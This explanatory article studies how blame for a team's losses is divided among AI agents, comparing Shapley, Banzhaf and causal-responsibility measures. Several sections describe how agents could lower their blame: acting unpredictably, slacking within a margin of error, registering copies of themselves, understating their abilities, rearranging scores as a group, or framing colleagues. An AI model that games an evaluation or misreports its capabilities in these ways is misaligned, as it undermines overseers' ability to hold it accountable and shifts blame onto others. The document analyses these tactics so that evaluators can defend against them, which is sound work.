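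To use this method with more than two agents, the researchers generally also drop the requirement that the outsiders act independently, and bound only the probability of each combination of their actions. Suppose three outsiders each choose action 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and a fourth agent wants an even split between actions 0 and 1. If the three choose independently, the fourth can guarantee at least a 0.375 probability of an even split. Under the looser bounds, each combination of the three outsiders' actions has a probability between 0.064 and 0.216, and the fourth can guarantee only a 0.284 probability of an even split. The coalition therefore seems able to repair less, so its members receive less blame.

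The other methods can be adapted in similar ways. For the Banzhaf index, only the weights change. Marginal contribution, which blames an agent for what it could have repaired alone, becomes the minimum of B_{i} minus the maximum of J. Average participation divides each coalition's reduced shortfall by the coalition's full size, because the evaluator can't be sure which members are pivotal. Max-efficient rationality uses the reduced shortfalls as its limits, but its guarantee is weaker, because its scores are only certain to be no higher than those of at least one full-information solution, which may not be the one a tie-breaking rule selects.

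### What the experiments found

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested these methods in the gridworld, where one agent can override another, and in the four-agent graph environment. They drew estimated policies at random within a maximum distance, or bound, of the true ones. A bound of 0.1 lets the estimate shift at most 10 percentage points of probability between actions in any state. The uncertainty set contained every policy within the same distance of the estimate, so it always included the true policy. The researchers tested bounds from 0.01 to 0.2 and averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

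In the gridworld, only the personal policy of the overridden agent, A1, was uncertain. In the graph environment, the team earned a reward when two agents were on each level. If the levels were unbalanced, the four agents moved to the emptier one with probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the levels were balanced, each agent repeated its last action with that same probability.

The point estimate typically over-blamed an agent, and did so more as uncertainty grew. One possible reason, seen in the pallet example, is that an error that lowers one agent's score can raise another's, so somebody may be over-blamed even when the total is too low. The most favourable policy kept the total valid but still over-blamed individual agents. The separate minimum never over-blamed anyone, but it assigned less blame as the bound grew.

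This caution takes a lot of processor time. The table gives the average in seconds on a laptop, as a range over the bounds tested.

| Shapley calculation | Gridworld, two agents | Graph, four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Known policies | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Point estimate | 0.46–0.47 | 2.0–2.1 |
| Most favourable policy | 1.1–1.2 | 3.8–3.9 |
| Separate minimum | 1.4–1.7 | 92–93 |

The most favourable policy requires only one robust optimisation. The separate minimum needs a minimum and a maximum for the different coalitions.

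Among the Blackstone-consistent versions of the five methods, average participation stayed closest to the scores it would have given with full information. The Shapley value moved further from its own full-information scores but assigned more total blame. The Banzhaf index also assigned more blame than average participation and was less robust, though both differences were smaller. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even at fairly small bounds.

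This comparison favours average participation because it assigns little blame. The researchers measured distance by adding up the absolute errors in the agents' scores. A Blackstone-consistent score is never too high, so the distance equals the total blame lost to uncertainty. A method that assigns little blame can lose only a little, and one that always assigns zero would have a distance of zero. Triantafyllou and colleagues make the same point about the zero method, and conclude that robustness and the amount of blame assigned sometimes conflict.

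Blame scores under marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality fell to zero for a different reason. The improvement one agent could make alone is often small, and the uncertainty about the team's return can exceed it, which leaves marginal contribution with no blame to assign. Max-efficient rationality can't blame an agent for more than marginal contribution does, so its scores fall to zero too. The Shapley value and average participation also count larger coalitions, including the full team, whose best return is known exactly because it doesn't depend on anyone's actual policy.

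### How far the properties survive

Scores computed under uncertainty may lack properties that the original method has. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that these properties still hold approximately if the scores stay close to the original method's. Suppose the absolute errors in the agents' scores add up to at most ε in every decision problem and for every uncertainty set. If the original method satisfies validity, efficiency, rationality, symmetry, invariance or average efficiency, that property will still hold to within ε. Any monotonicity property it satisfies will hold to within 2ε.

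The factor of two arises because monotonicity compares an agent's blame in two situations, and one score may be too low by ε and the other too high by ε. If marginal contribution had an ε of 0.1, an agent's blame could rise by up to 0.2 even though the agent improved the return.

The theorem does not show that ε is small. In the pallet example, the relaxed Shapley scores are 2.2 and 5.4 instead of 3.5 and 7.5, a total error of 3.4. The theorem would then guarantee contribution monotonicity only to within 6.8 at best, which is nearly twice robot 1's true blame.

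### The incentive to be unpredictable

Cautious scores assign too little blame, so they can weaken incentives even under a method that otherwise rewards good work, such as marginal contribution. Suppose robot 1 carries boxes in 22 of 25 logged rounds and waits in the other three. The team loses an average of 0.72 per round as a result, which would be robot 1's blame if the evaluator had full information. But the 95% interval for q reaches 1, so the evaluator can't rule out that robot 1 always carries boxes, and the cautious score is zero. An agent can therefore slack without penalty if it stays within the margin of error. With 400 rounds at the same rate, robot 1's score would be about 0.53.

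The definition of the separate minimum implies a further problem, which the experiments could not reveal because the agents' policies were fixed. Adding policies to an uncertainty set can lower the minimum over that set but can't raise it, so an agent can only benefit from being harder to predict. If the evaluator knew nothing about q, robot 1's exact minimum would be 3 instead of 3.5. Under the relaxed calculation that the researchers used in practice, its blame would be zero. Robot 2's blame would also fall, from 7.5 to 4, because of robot 1's unpredictability.

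An agent can achieve this without tampering with the logs. If robot 1 carries boxes in all 25 rounds, an exact 95% interval for q runs from about 0.86 to 1. If it chooses at random each time, the interval is nearly three times as wide. Randomising also lowers the team's return somewhat, so the agent would again receive less blame for worse work. The evaluator could weaken this incentive by observing erratic agents for longer, until all the agents' intervals were equally narrow, but that would be difficult in states that the team rarely visits.

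### Is the Banzhaf value better at tolerating noise?

Results from data valuation seem to favour the Banzhaf formula when information is poor. Here the players are training examples, and a coalition's value is the accuracy of a model trained on them. Training involves chance, so the same examples can give different accuracies. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) scored 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.86 for Banzhaf scores and 0.04 for Shapley scores, where 1 means the images were in the same order every time.

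They also prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue. Semivalues are methods that keep the standard properties of the Shapley value except efficiency. The safety margin is the smallest disturbance to the coalition values that could reverse the order of two players whose average contributions differ by at least τ at every coalition size. The worst disturbance targets the coalitions with the largest weights, so it does the least damage when all weights are equal, as they are for the Banzhaf value.

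The table uses their formulas to show the typical error per coalition that each method can tolerate, as a multiple of τ. Leave-one-out, another semivalue, counts only what a player adds to the coalition of all the other players.

| Players | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.50 |

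The difference is enormous for training sets with thousands of examples but hardly matters for a team of four agents. The safety margin also concerns only the order of the scores, which is enough for discarding bad training data. An evaluator who charges agents for a loss also needs the sizes of the scores to be right, and the Banzhaf index can over-blame agents even when every value is known exactly.

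Moreover, the result covers the worst disturbance of any kind, while real errors have a pattern. Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, study a family of formulas in which each other player joins the coalition with probability w. The ordinary Banzhaf value has w = 0.5. In their model of noise, the covariance between the errors of two coalitions is a product with one factor for each player: σ₁₁ if the player is in neither coalition, σ₂₂ if it is in both and σ₁₂ if it is in just one. They prove that, when σ₁₂ is smaller than the other two, the most robust semivalue has

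w* = (σ₁₁ − σ₁₂) / (σ₁₁ + σ₂₂ − 2σ₁₂)

This equals 0.5 only if σ₁₁ = σ₂₂. In their experiments with real training noise, the best value of w varied across settings.

For blame, the errors come from the policies of agents outside the coalition, because those inside it are replaced by best responders. This suggests that σ₁₁ is larger than σ₂₂, so the most robust formula would favour large coalitions. If σ₁₁ were four times σ₂₂ and σ₁₂ were zero, w* would be 0.8. In a team of four, a blame-minimising agent's objective would then give the actual team a weight of 0.008, compared with 0.125 under the Banzhaf index and 0.25 under the Shapley value. Under these assumptions, the formula most robust to noise gives the agent even less reason to care about its team's actual return.

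More recent work on data valuation also gives the Banzhaf value only partial support. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) finds that Banzhaf rankings change least when the measure of model performance changes, although the semivalues it compared did about equally well on one dataset. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) finds Banzhaf rankings much more stable than Shapley rankings when the handling of very small training sets changes, but about as unstable under two other kinds of change. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026), adding noise points to a dataset left the original points' Banzhaf values unchanged and cut their total Shapley value by over 25%. That experiment added irrelevant players, whereas someone evaluating agents usually knows which agents are on the team but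 not how they behave.

### Intervals and averages

An evaluator could report a range instead of one cautious number. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) distinguishes games whose coalition values are known only imprecisely, for example as intervals, from games whose values depend on chance. The Shapley value has a version for intervals, but *Cost allocations in interval inventory situations* (2025) notes that it is well defined only for size-monotonic games, in which adding members to a coalition never makes its interval narrower.

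Coalition shortfalls can easily break this condition. With q between 0.4 and 0.8, the shortfall that robot 2 could repair alone lies between 2.8 and 8.4, a width of 5.6. The shortfall that both robots could repair together lies between 9.2 and 11.6, a width of 2.4. The pair's interval is narrower because their best joint return is certain.

Grabisch and Lorenzini also describe a two-step scheme from the 1970s, in which players are promised provisional payoffs that are later scaled to match the amount available. An evaluator could do something similar, since a team's return is often easier to measure than its members' policies. Scaling the point-estimate scores of 3.6 and 6.8 to the true shortfall of 11 gives 3.81 and 7.19. This corrects the total but over-blames robot 1 by more than before.

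Another option is to treat the score itself as random. In *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, Jia and Pei (2026) consider hospitals that each provide a new random sample of patient records whenever someone trains a model, so each hospital's Shapley value changes from one set of samples to the next. Jia and Pei draw many sets, compute the scores for each, and report the average and variance. An evaluator of agents could sample plausible policies in the same way, if there were a good basis for deciding how likely each one was.

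If all values of q from 0.4 to 0.8 are equally likely, robot 1's average blame is 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and robot 2's is 6.8 with a standard deviation of 0.81. Robot 2's blame is much less certain, even though the evaluator knows exactly what robot 2 does, because it depends heavily on what robot 1 does. Averaging violates Blackstone consistency, since robot 1 receives more than its true blame of 3.5. But in this example it also removes robot 1's automatic reward for being unpredictable, because widening the range of q equally in both directions leaves both averages unchanged.

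## Can agents lower their blame by splitting, duplicating or misreporting?

The calculations so far took as given which agents are on the team and what each could have done. The company that runs an agent can sometimes influence both. One program can join a team under several names, and an evaluator may have to rely on companies' descriptions of what their agents can do. Copying or misdescribing an agent need not change how the team performs, but it changes the coalition shortfalls from which the evaluator computes blame.

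### Adding a redundant copy

Suppose agents A and B must both change their policies to repair a loss of 1. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index both assign each agent a blame of 1/2. A's owner then adds a copy that behaves like A and could have done A's part of the repair instead. The loss is still 1, but repairing it now requires B and either A or the copy.

Under the Shapley value, a copy makes a difference only if it joins after B and before the other copy. Each copy does so in one of the six joining orders, so A's owner receives 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 of the blame. B makes the difference in the other four orders, so its blame rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

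Under the Banzhaf index, each copy makes a difference to only one of the four sets the other agents can form, the set containing B alone. Each of the two copies therefore has a blame of 1/4, and their owner's total stays at 1/2. B now makes a difference to three of its four sets, so its blame rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and the team's total blame is 1.25.

The result changes if either A or B could have repaired the loss alone. Adding the copy makes three interchangeable agents, each with a Shapley score of 1/3, so the duplicator's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Its Banzhaf total stays at 1/2, while B's Banzhaf score falls to 1/4.

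| Copies added | A's Shapley total if both must change | A's Shapley total if either is enough | A's Banzhaf total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 9 | 1/11 | 10/11 | 0.01 |

If A's fault was to block a doorway and its copy blocks the doorway too, both must move before B can do its part. All three agents are then necessary, and the combined Shapley blame for A and its copy is 2/3, up from 1/2 for A alone. So copying helps an owner whose agent failed to do something necessary, but it can increase the owner's blame if the agent was in the way.

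*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) studies the same kind of split for payments. When a contributor and one partner are both necessary, the contributor can raise its total Shapley share from 1/2 to k/(k+1) by splitting into k identities that are all necessary. The paper concludes that a mechanism cannot both pay each reported identity its exact Shapley value and prevent contributors from gaining by using false names.

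When all the agents must change, a company can lower its blame by merging the agents it runs. If it runs five of ten agents, its share of the Shapley blame is 1/2. Registering the five as a single agent cuts that share to 1/6.

### From payments to blame

The main theorems on duplication concern data markets. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, consider sellers who pool their data to train a model and share the buyer's payment. One seller enters the same data under several names. These games have diminishing returns (they are submodular), and a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already contains the data.

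They prove that under the Shapley value, a seller's total payoff rises or stays the same with each copy of its data, and approaches what the data would earn alone. Under the Banzhaf value, the first copy doesn't change the total, and further copies push it towards zero. They therefore call the Banzhaf value "replication robust", but not the Shapley value.

These labels don't carry over to blame, because a seller wants a high score and a blamed agent wants a low one. Coalition shortfalls also need not be submodular, as the idle robots showed. Fortunately, the formula that Han and colleagues derive for the first copy does not depend on submodularity. In a team of n agents, copying changes agent i's total Shapley score by

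Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / (n+1)! · (n − 1 − 2|S|) · m_i(S)

where the sum runs over every set S of the other original agents. The factor n − 1 − 2|S| is positive if S contains fewer than half of them and negative if it contains more. In a team of three, the total weights on coalitions of zero, one and two others change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An agent that mattered mainly to small coalitions therefore gets more Shapley blame after copying itself, and one that mattered mainly to large coalitions gets less.

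As the number of copies grows, the agent's total Shapley blame approaches Δ_i, the loss it could have repaired alone. In a coordination failure where Δ_i is zero, the owner can bring the agent's total blame as close to zero as they like by adding copies, and the blame it avoids is shifted to the other agents.

Under the simpler Banzhaf formula, adding k copies multiplies the agent's total by (k+1)/2^k, whatever the coalition shortfalls are. This deters a data seller from duplicating, but it rewards a blamed agent for doing so, since an agent with ten identities would keep only about 2% of its original blame. Han and colleagues' "robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to small coalitions, has the same drawback in submodular games.

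Their experiments agree with the theorems for payments. They trained image classifiers and a forest-type classifier on pooled data, with three to five honest sellers and one that copied its data. The copier's share of the payments grew with the number of copies under the Shapley value but not under the Banzhaf value. A player's average contribution also fell as coalitions grew, as the theorems assume. This assumption is plausible for training data, but the experiments did not test coordination failures, where copying lowers Shapley blame.

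Other blame methods respond differently to a single redundant copy. The scores below follow from their definitions, for the same two-agent loss of 1.

| Method | A's total if both must change | A's total if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 2/3 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 |
| Average participation | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.5 → 0.67 |

None of these three rewards the copy. Equal division does reward merging, since an owner with fewer registered agents receives fewer shares.

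An evaluator could try to delete duplicates, but small changes may disguise them. Han and colleagues show that if a disguised copy adds at most ε to any coalition that already contains another copy, the total after adding k copies differs by at most (k+1)ε from the total with exact copies. When ε is small, disguised copying therefore has almost the same effect. A better defence is to find out who owns each identity and score each owner as one player. Copying then brings no benefit, but the company with five of the ten necessary agents gets the lower share of 1/6. The evaluator has to decide whether that company should count as one participant or five.

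### Bringing in someone else who could have helped

A real colleague can have the same effect as a copy. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *Incentives to Invite Others to Form Larger Coalitions*, study players who can invite others to join a project. In their example, a player does a job worth 1 and could invite a friend able to do the same job. The player's Shapley payoff is 1 alone, but each gets 1/2 if the friend joins, so the player has a reason not to invite the friend.

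For blame, the incentive is reversed. If only one agent could have prevented a loss of 1, its Shapley blame is 1. If an idle colleague could also have prevented the loss alone, each agent's blame is 1/2. An agent can therefore lower its blame by recruiting such a colleague, even if the colleague never does anything.

Zhang and Zhao's fix is the permission Shapley value, which counts an invited player's work only in coalitions that also include the player who sent the invitation. The first player then keeps the full payoff of 1 and the friend gets nothing. Applying this rule to blame would remove the benefit of recruiting a bystander. It would also give a recruiter half the blame for a loss that only the recruit could have repaired, as happens with payoffs in their example. Blame-averse agents might then avoid recruiting anyone, including agents the team needs.

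### Misreporting what an agent can do

*Coalitional Games with Stochastic Characteristic Functions and Private Types* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a player gains by exaggerating. A team must complete two tasks, one after the other, within two units of time. Players 1 and 2 can do the first task, and players 3 and 4 can do the second. Players 1 and 3 finish in one unit with probability 3/4 and otherwise take three. Players 2 and 4 finish in one unit with probability 1/4 and otherwise take two.

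Only the players know these probabilities, so the organiser has to ask them. If everyone is truthful, the organiser assigns players 1 and 3, who meet the deadline with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. The Shapley formula divides this value into 47/192 each for players 1 and 3 and 7/192 each for players 2 and 4.

If player 1 claims that it always finishes in one unit, its payoff rises to 67/192. The organiser's assignment and the true chance of success, 9/16, stay the same, but the formula now divides 3/4 because it uses player 1's report.

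The proposed repair ties payment to observed performance. After the work is done, the organiser recalculates player 1's contributions using the time it actually took. In the example, player 1 receives 67/192 if it finished in one unit and owes 13/192 if it took three. Its expected payment is

3/4 × 67/192 − 1/4 × 13/192 = 47/192

with or without the exaggeration.

Players 2 and 4 received no task, so the organiser observes nothing about them and they can still exaggerate. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a bonus that pays an unassigned player as if it were as good as the one who got the task, so exaggerating can't earn it more. In the example, the bonus raises the payments to players 2 and 4 from 7/192 to 21/192 each. Expected payments then total 136/192, which exceeds the project's expected value of 108/192.

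Zhao and colleagues note that a simpler rule is also truthful. It splits the reward equally if the project meets its deadline and pays nothing otherwise. This rule never pays out more than the team produced, but it ignores differences in ability.

An agent facing blame would understate its abilities, since it can't be held responsible for a repair it couldn't have made. On the snowy road, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2. If its maker persuades the evaluator that the figure was 0.6, the same as for the second car, the first car's Shapley blame drops from 0.64 to 0.32. The second car's blame rises from 0.24 to 0.32, even though the false report was only about the first car.

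Tying the score to observed performance is harder here, because blame depends on what agents could have done but didn't. Neither car braked, so the crash doesn't show how well either would have stopped, just as there is no performance to observe for a player who received no task. The evaluator could test the brakes afterwards, but an agent that can choose how hard to try might fail on purpose, so only a good result would reliably show what it can do.

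A counterpart to the bonus would be to assume that every car could have stopped as well as the best one. The second car would then gain nothing by understating its grip, but its blame would double to 0.48. With the first car's 0.64, the total blame would be 1.12, more than the 0.88 the cars could have prevented.

### Groups that rearrange their scores

Members of a group can also cooperate to lower their combined blame. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* calls a rule reallocation-proof if a group cannot raise its total by changing how worth is distributed among its own members and subgroups. The change must not affect the worth of the whole group, what outsiders add to any part of it, or what outsiders are worth on their own.

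The Shapley value has this property. Outsiders' marginal contributions don't change, so by contribution monotonicity their scores stay the same. The full team's worth doesn't change either, so by efficiency the group's total can't change.

The paper illustrates this with three advertising services: search, display and email. Each combination has a score for how many customers it wins. Email alone scores −10, because customers treat it as spam, but it scores 40 with search and 1 with display. All three together score 54. The managers of email and search notice that 12 of their joint 40 comes from follow-up emails triggered by searches, and they attribute that 12 to email alone, which raises email's own score from −10 to 2.

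To keep display's contribution unchanged, they must also add 12 to the score for email and display together. Otherwise, adding display to email appears to lower the score by 1 instead of raising it by 11. The following changes in Shapley payoff come from applying the formula to each version.

| Scores that rise by 12 | Email | Search | Display | Email and search together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email alone; email with display | +6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
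| Email alone | +4 | −2 | −2 | +2 |

In the first version, search loses exactly what email gains. In the second, the pair gains 2 at display's expense. Reallocation-proofness does not apply to the second version because display's contribution has changed.

These results also hold for a group that wants a lower total. Any permitted rearrangement can be reversed, so reallocation-proofness requires the total to stay the same. For example, a pair facing blame could lower its total by 2 by reversing the second version.

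A stronger property, strong reallocation-proofness, would close this gap by also covering changes that affect what outsiders add to parts of the group. The changes need only preserve the values of coalitions made up entirely of outsiders and coalitions that contain the whole group. The paper proves that, with three or more players, equal division is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property.

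The published proof uses games in which a larger coalition can be worth less than a smaller one, which coalition shortfalls do not allow. A slightly different argument works for blame:

1. Take the group of everyone except agent i. Strong reallocation-proofness and efficiency imply that i's blame can depend only on Δ_i, on what all the others could repair together, and on the full shortfall Δ.
2. Consider a problem in which any coalition of i and at least one other agent could repair all of Δ. Agent i alone could repair some amount a, all the others together could repair b, and smaller groups without i could repair nothing.
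3. Now vary a and b. For every other agent, the three numbers in step 1 stay at 0, Δ and Δ, so its blame stays the same. By efficiency, i's blame must stay the same too.
4. Agent i's blame therefore depends only on Δ. Since this holds for every agent, the rule must give the same scores in any problem with that shortfall, including one where all agents are interchangeable. Symmetry then gives each of them Δ/n.

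Full protection against groups therefore requires scores that contain no information about individual agents. This protection also depends on the number of agents being fixed, so it doesn't prevent a company from merging its agents to lower its share.

The paper's other main property, weak coalitional monotonicity, applies coalitional monotonicity to a group's total instead of to each member. With payments, this stops a group from profiting by hiding what it produced. It has the opposite effect on blame, because hiding what the group could have repaired never raises the group's total blame and, under the Shapley value, always lowers it.

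Any two of the three idle robots could have lifted the crate. If the owner of robots 1 and 2 convinces the evaluator that those two could not have lifted it together, their combined Shapley blame falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Robot 3's blame rises from 1/3 to 2/3 because it now appears necessary for every repair.

### Where self-protection ends and an attack begins

The main case assumes that agents do not tamper with the blame given to others. An agent can shift blame onto other agents just by changing its own policy, so the assumption has to restrict what agents do to the evaluator's information, regardless of how the blame scores change.

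A test based on harm would also have different results for pay and blame. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a "copier attack", in which a player copies another's work and takes part of its pay. If the score is blame, an agent that learns to repair a loss its colleague can already repair takes on part of the colleague's blame. This benefits the colleague and gives the agent a reason not to learn the skill.

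The assumption rules out false names, false claims about abilities and attempts to frame a colleague by falsifying evidence about it. Changing the formula does little to prevent framing, because every formula depends on accurate inputs. The evaluator needs secure records and independent checks. Reallocation-proofness suggests starting with the list of agents, the full shortfall and the marginal contributions of agents outside a group. If these are correct, no false claim about the group's inner workings can change an outsider's Shapley score.

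Truthful information does not prevent every manipulation, because a group can also make binding agreements in advance, as *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* points out. For example, the owner of robots 1 and 2 could remove the link they use to coordinate, so that they actually cannot lift together. The evaluator would then correctly record that the pair could not have repaired anything, and robot 3 would still receive 2/3 of the blame.

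## Does tracing the causes of a particular failure give better incentives?

The blame scores discussed so far measure expected performance rather than the outcome of any single run. After a real collision, people usually ask whose actions caused it. To answer, an evaluator takes the record of the run, changes some of the actions and works out whether the collision would still have happened.

The evaluator must first decide what counts as a failure. An agent then bears no responsibility for a run that ended well, even if its policy was reckless.

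### Counting the missing changes

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure called the degree of responsibility in 2004. An agent's degree is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that must happen before the agent's own change matters. If the agent could have prevented the failure by itself, k is 0 and its degree is 1. An agent whose change could never matter has a degree of 0. Each of the three idle robots needs one other robot to start lifting before its own effort counts, so each has a degree of 1/2. These add up to 1.5, which the measure allows. As Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out, degrees of responsibility need not sum to 1.

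In the two-agent game, helping the team raised agent 1's Shapley blame from 1 to 1.1. Suppose failure means any reward below 2, and agent 2 plays 0 as before.

| Agent 1's action | Reward | Failure | Degree of agent 1 | Degree of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | no | 0 | 0 |

Whether agent 1 plays 0 or 1, it could have secured the full reward by playing 2, so its degree of responsibility is 1 in either case. Switching from 0 to 1 no longer increases its blame, but doesn't reduce it either, because rewards of 0 and 0.9 both count as failures. If only rewards below 0.9 counted as failures, agent 1 would bear no responsibility when it played 1.

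In the pallet example, the degree of responsibility can punish useful work. Robot 1 can either carry boxes, which earns 6, or wait for a parked colleague to help it move a pallet worth 14.

| Robot 1's policy | Return | Degree of robot 1 if failure means less than 14 | Degree of robot 1 if failure means less than 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry boxes | 6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Wait by the pallet | 0 | 0 | 1 |

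If any outcome below 14 counts as a failure, robot 1 can lower its degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 0 by abandoning the boxes. While it carries them, both robots would have to change to move the pallet, so k is 1. Once it waits by the pallet, only a change by robot 2 can help. The degree of responsibility therefore lacks performance monotonicity, for the same reason as the Shapley value. If only outcomes below 6 count as failures, robot 1 has the right incentive.

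### Luck in one run and over many

Responsibility for a single outcome depends heavily on luck. In the gridworld step where agent A1 has a 15% chance of entering a dangerous cell, A2 can intervene to stop it. If A2 does nothing, its degree of responsibility is 1 when A1 enters the cell and 0 the other 85% of the time, even though A2 made the same decision.

Over many runs, this luck averages out, and one simple version of the measure then has good incentives. Suppose the evaluator gives an agent a responsibility of 1 for each failure it could have prevented by changing only its own actions, and 0 otherwise. Its average responsibility is then

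P(some choice by the agent would have succeeded) − P(success)

Chance and the teammates' policies determine the first term, so the agent can't influence it. An agent that raises the team's probability of success by 0.1 lowers its average responsibility by exactly 0.1. If performance is measured by the probability of success, this version has performance monotonicity.

We can see the difference from the Shapley value by halving the rewards in the two-agent game and treating them as probabilities of success. When agent 1 switches from 0 to 1, the probability of success rises from 0 to 0.45. Agent 1 could have prevented every failure by playing 2, so its average responsibility equals the probability of failure, which falls from 1 to 0.55.

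Like marginal contribution, this version assigns no responsibility when preventing the failure would have required several agents to change together, as with the idle robots. Giving partial responsibility for such failures, as Chockler and Halpern do, brings back the bad incentive in the pallet example.

Tracing the causes of a particular failure also means judging agents with hindsight. Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two corridors, exactly one of which is open each day, and can't tell which. It gets stuck half the time, and each time the other corridor would have worked, so its average responsibility is 0.5, although no policy could do better. The extra blame is the same whatever the robot does, so it doesn't distort the robot's choices, but the owner could reasonably object to paying for it.

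Averages also need many runs. They offer little help after a rare disaster, when the evaluator has a single failure to judge.

### Blame for groups

Some failures can be prevented only if several agents change their actions together, so an evaluator may want to start from what whole groups could have done. Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern took this approach in 2019. In their account, a group's blameworthiness depends on how much its members, acting together, could have lowered the probability of the bad outcome, given certain beliefs about how that outcome might come about. The group can be less blameworthy if its members would have had to sacrifice something to act differently.

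Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. They show that this division has desirable properties, as Mu and Najib note. Young's theorem, the usual justification for the Shapley value, applies here too.

Using the Shapley value also brings back its incentive problem. In the two-agent game, with failure defined as a reward below 2, known policies and no cost of changing, each agent gets half the blame if both play 0, because either could have prevented the failure alone. If agent 1 switches to action 1, only agent 1 can prevent the failure, so its blame rises from 1/2 to 1. The degree of responsibility stayed at 1 for this switch because it doesn't divide a fixed total.

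### Causes in a sequence of decisions

In longer tasks, changing one action can change what every agent does afterwards. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) study decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, in which each agent acts on its own information and may not see the full state. They turn such a problem into a structural causal model, which expresses each event as a fixed function of earlier events and a random noise term. If the evaluator knows all the noise terms, it can replay the run with different actions but the same noise.

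In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under a leading definition of causation, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had gone into the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

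The researchers' own definition works in two steps:

1. Find a smallest set of action changes that would have prevented the failure.
2. Call an action in this set a cause if the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it. The remaining changes are supporting changes, because they replace actions taken in circumstances that would no longer have arisen.

In the poisoned wine example, only the assassin's action is a cause. Changing that action alone would have prevented the failure, so the bodyguard's choice is not in any smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented it.

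This definition extends the degree of responsibility to sequences. An agent's degree is the number of its causes in such a set divided by the size of the set, using the set that gives the highest result. An agent can manipulate this formula. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a drink and takes the first. If the assassin had no plan to use the second, its degree is 1. If it would have used the second chance after missing the first, saving the victim requires two changes, and only the first is a cause. The backup plan therefore reduces the assassin's degree of responsibility to 1/2.

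They fix this by leaving an agent's own supporting changes out of the count, which restores the degree to 1. They also replace the maximum with a weighted average over the sets, because the number of ways an agent could have prevented the failure indicates how much power it had. They compare the resulting guarantee to performance monotonicity, but the guarantee covers only this kind of manipulation. In the pallet example, where failure means less than 14, robot 1 still has a degree of 1/2 for carrying boxes and 0 for waiting, because neither robot makes a supporting change.

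To compare definitions, the researchers used a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. They examined 250 games that the team under study had lost or drawn. Even a simple five-round draw had 19 combinations of causes and supporting changes. In games where the team took 12 actions, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly labelled at least two supporting actions as causes half the time. Correcting such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the attribution method. All the players followed fixed rules, so the experiment shows how much the definition matters but not how agents would respond to the scores.

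### Searching for the causes

Finding every cause by brute force quickly becomes impractical. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a faster search. It builds a set of changes one at a time by choosing a time step, an agent and an alternative action, then replays the run to see whether the outcome changes. It spends more time on branches where it has already found high responsibility, and skips any set that contains a smaller one already found to change the outcome.

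They tested the new method on 50 failed games for each version of three card games, with 10 searches per game. For one ten-card game of Euchre, an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion simulated steps, while the new method found the exact degrees within 420,000. For Spades, the figures were 6.2 billion and 350,000. Some searches fell short only in a 13-card bidding game, where 96% matched the best known lower bounds on the agents' degrees.

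These results assume that the evaluator knows the noise terms. When it doesn't, the method draws ten plausible sets of noise terms, computes the degrees for each and averages them. More than 75% of searches then came within 0.25 of the correct degree for every agent. An error of 0.25 is large, since it is the difference between an agent who needed one other change and one who needed three. More computing time can't always remove the error, because the record may not contain enough information about the noise.

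The search makes the degrees cheaper to compute but doesn't change the incentives they create. Triantafyllou and Radanovic don't test performance monotonicity.

### When no record can settle what would have happened

An evaluator who knows all the probabilities may still be unable to determine a counterfactual. Suppose again that each of the delivery robot's two corridors is blocked half the time, but the evaluator doesn't know why. The robot took the left corridor and got stuck. If a single obstacle moves between the corridors, the right one was open. If flooding blocks both at once, the right one was blocked. If the blockages are independent, there is a one-half chance that the right one was open.

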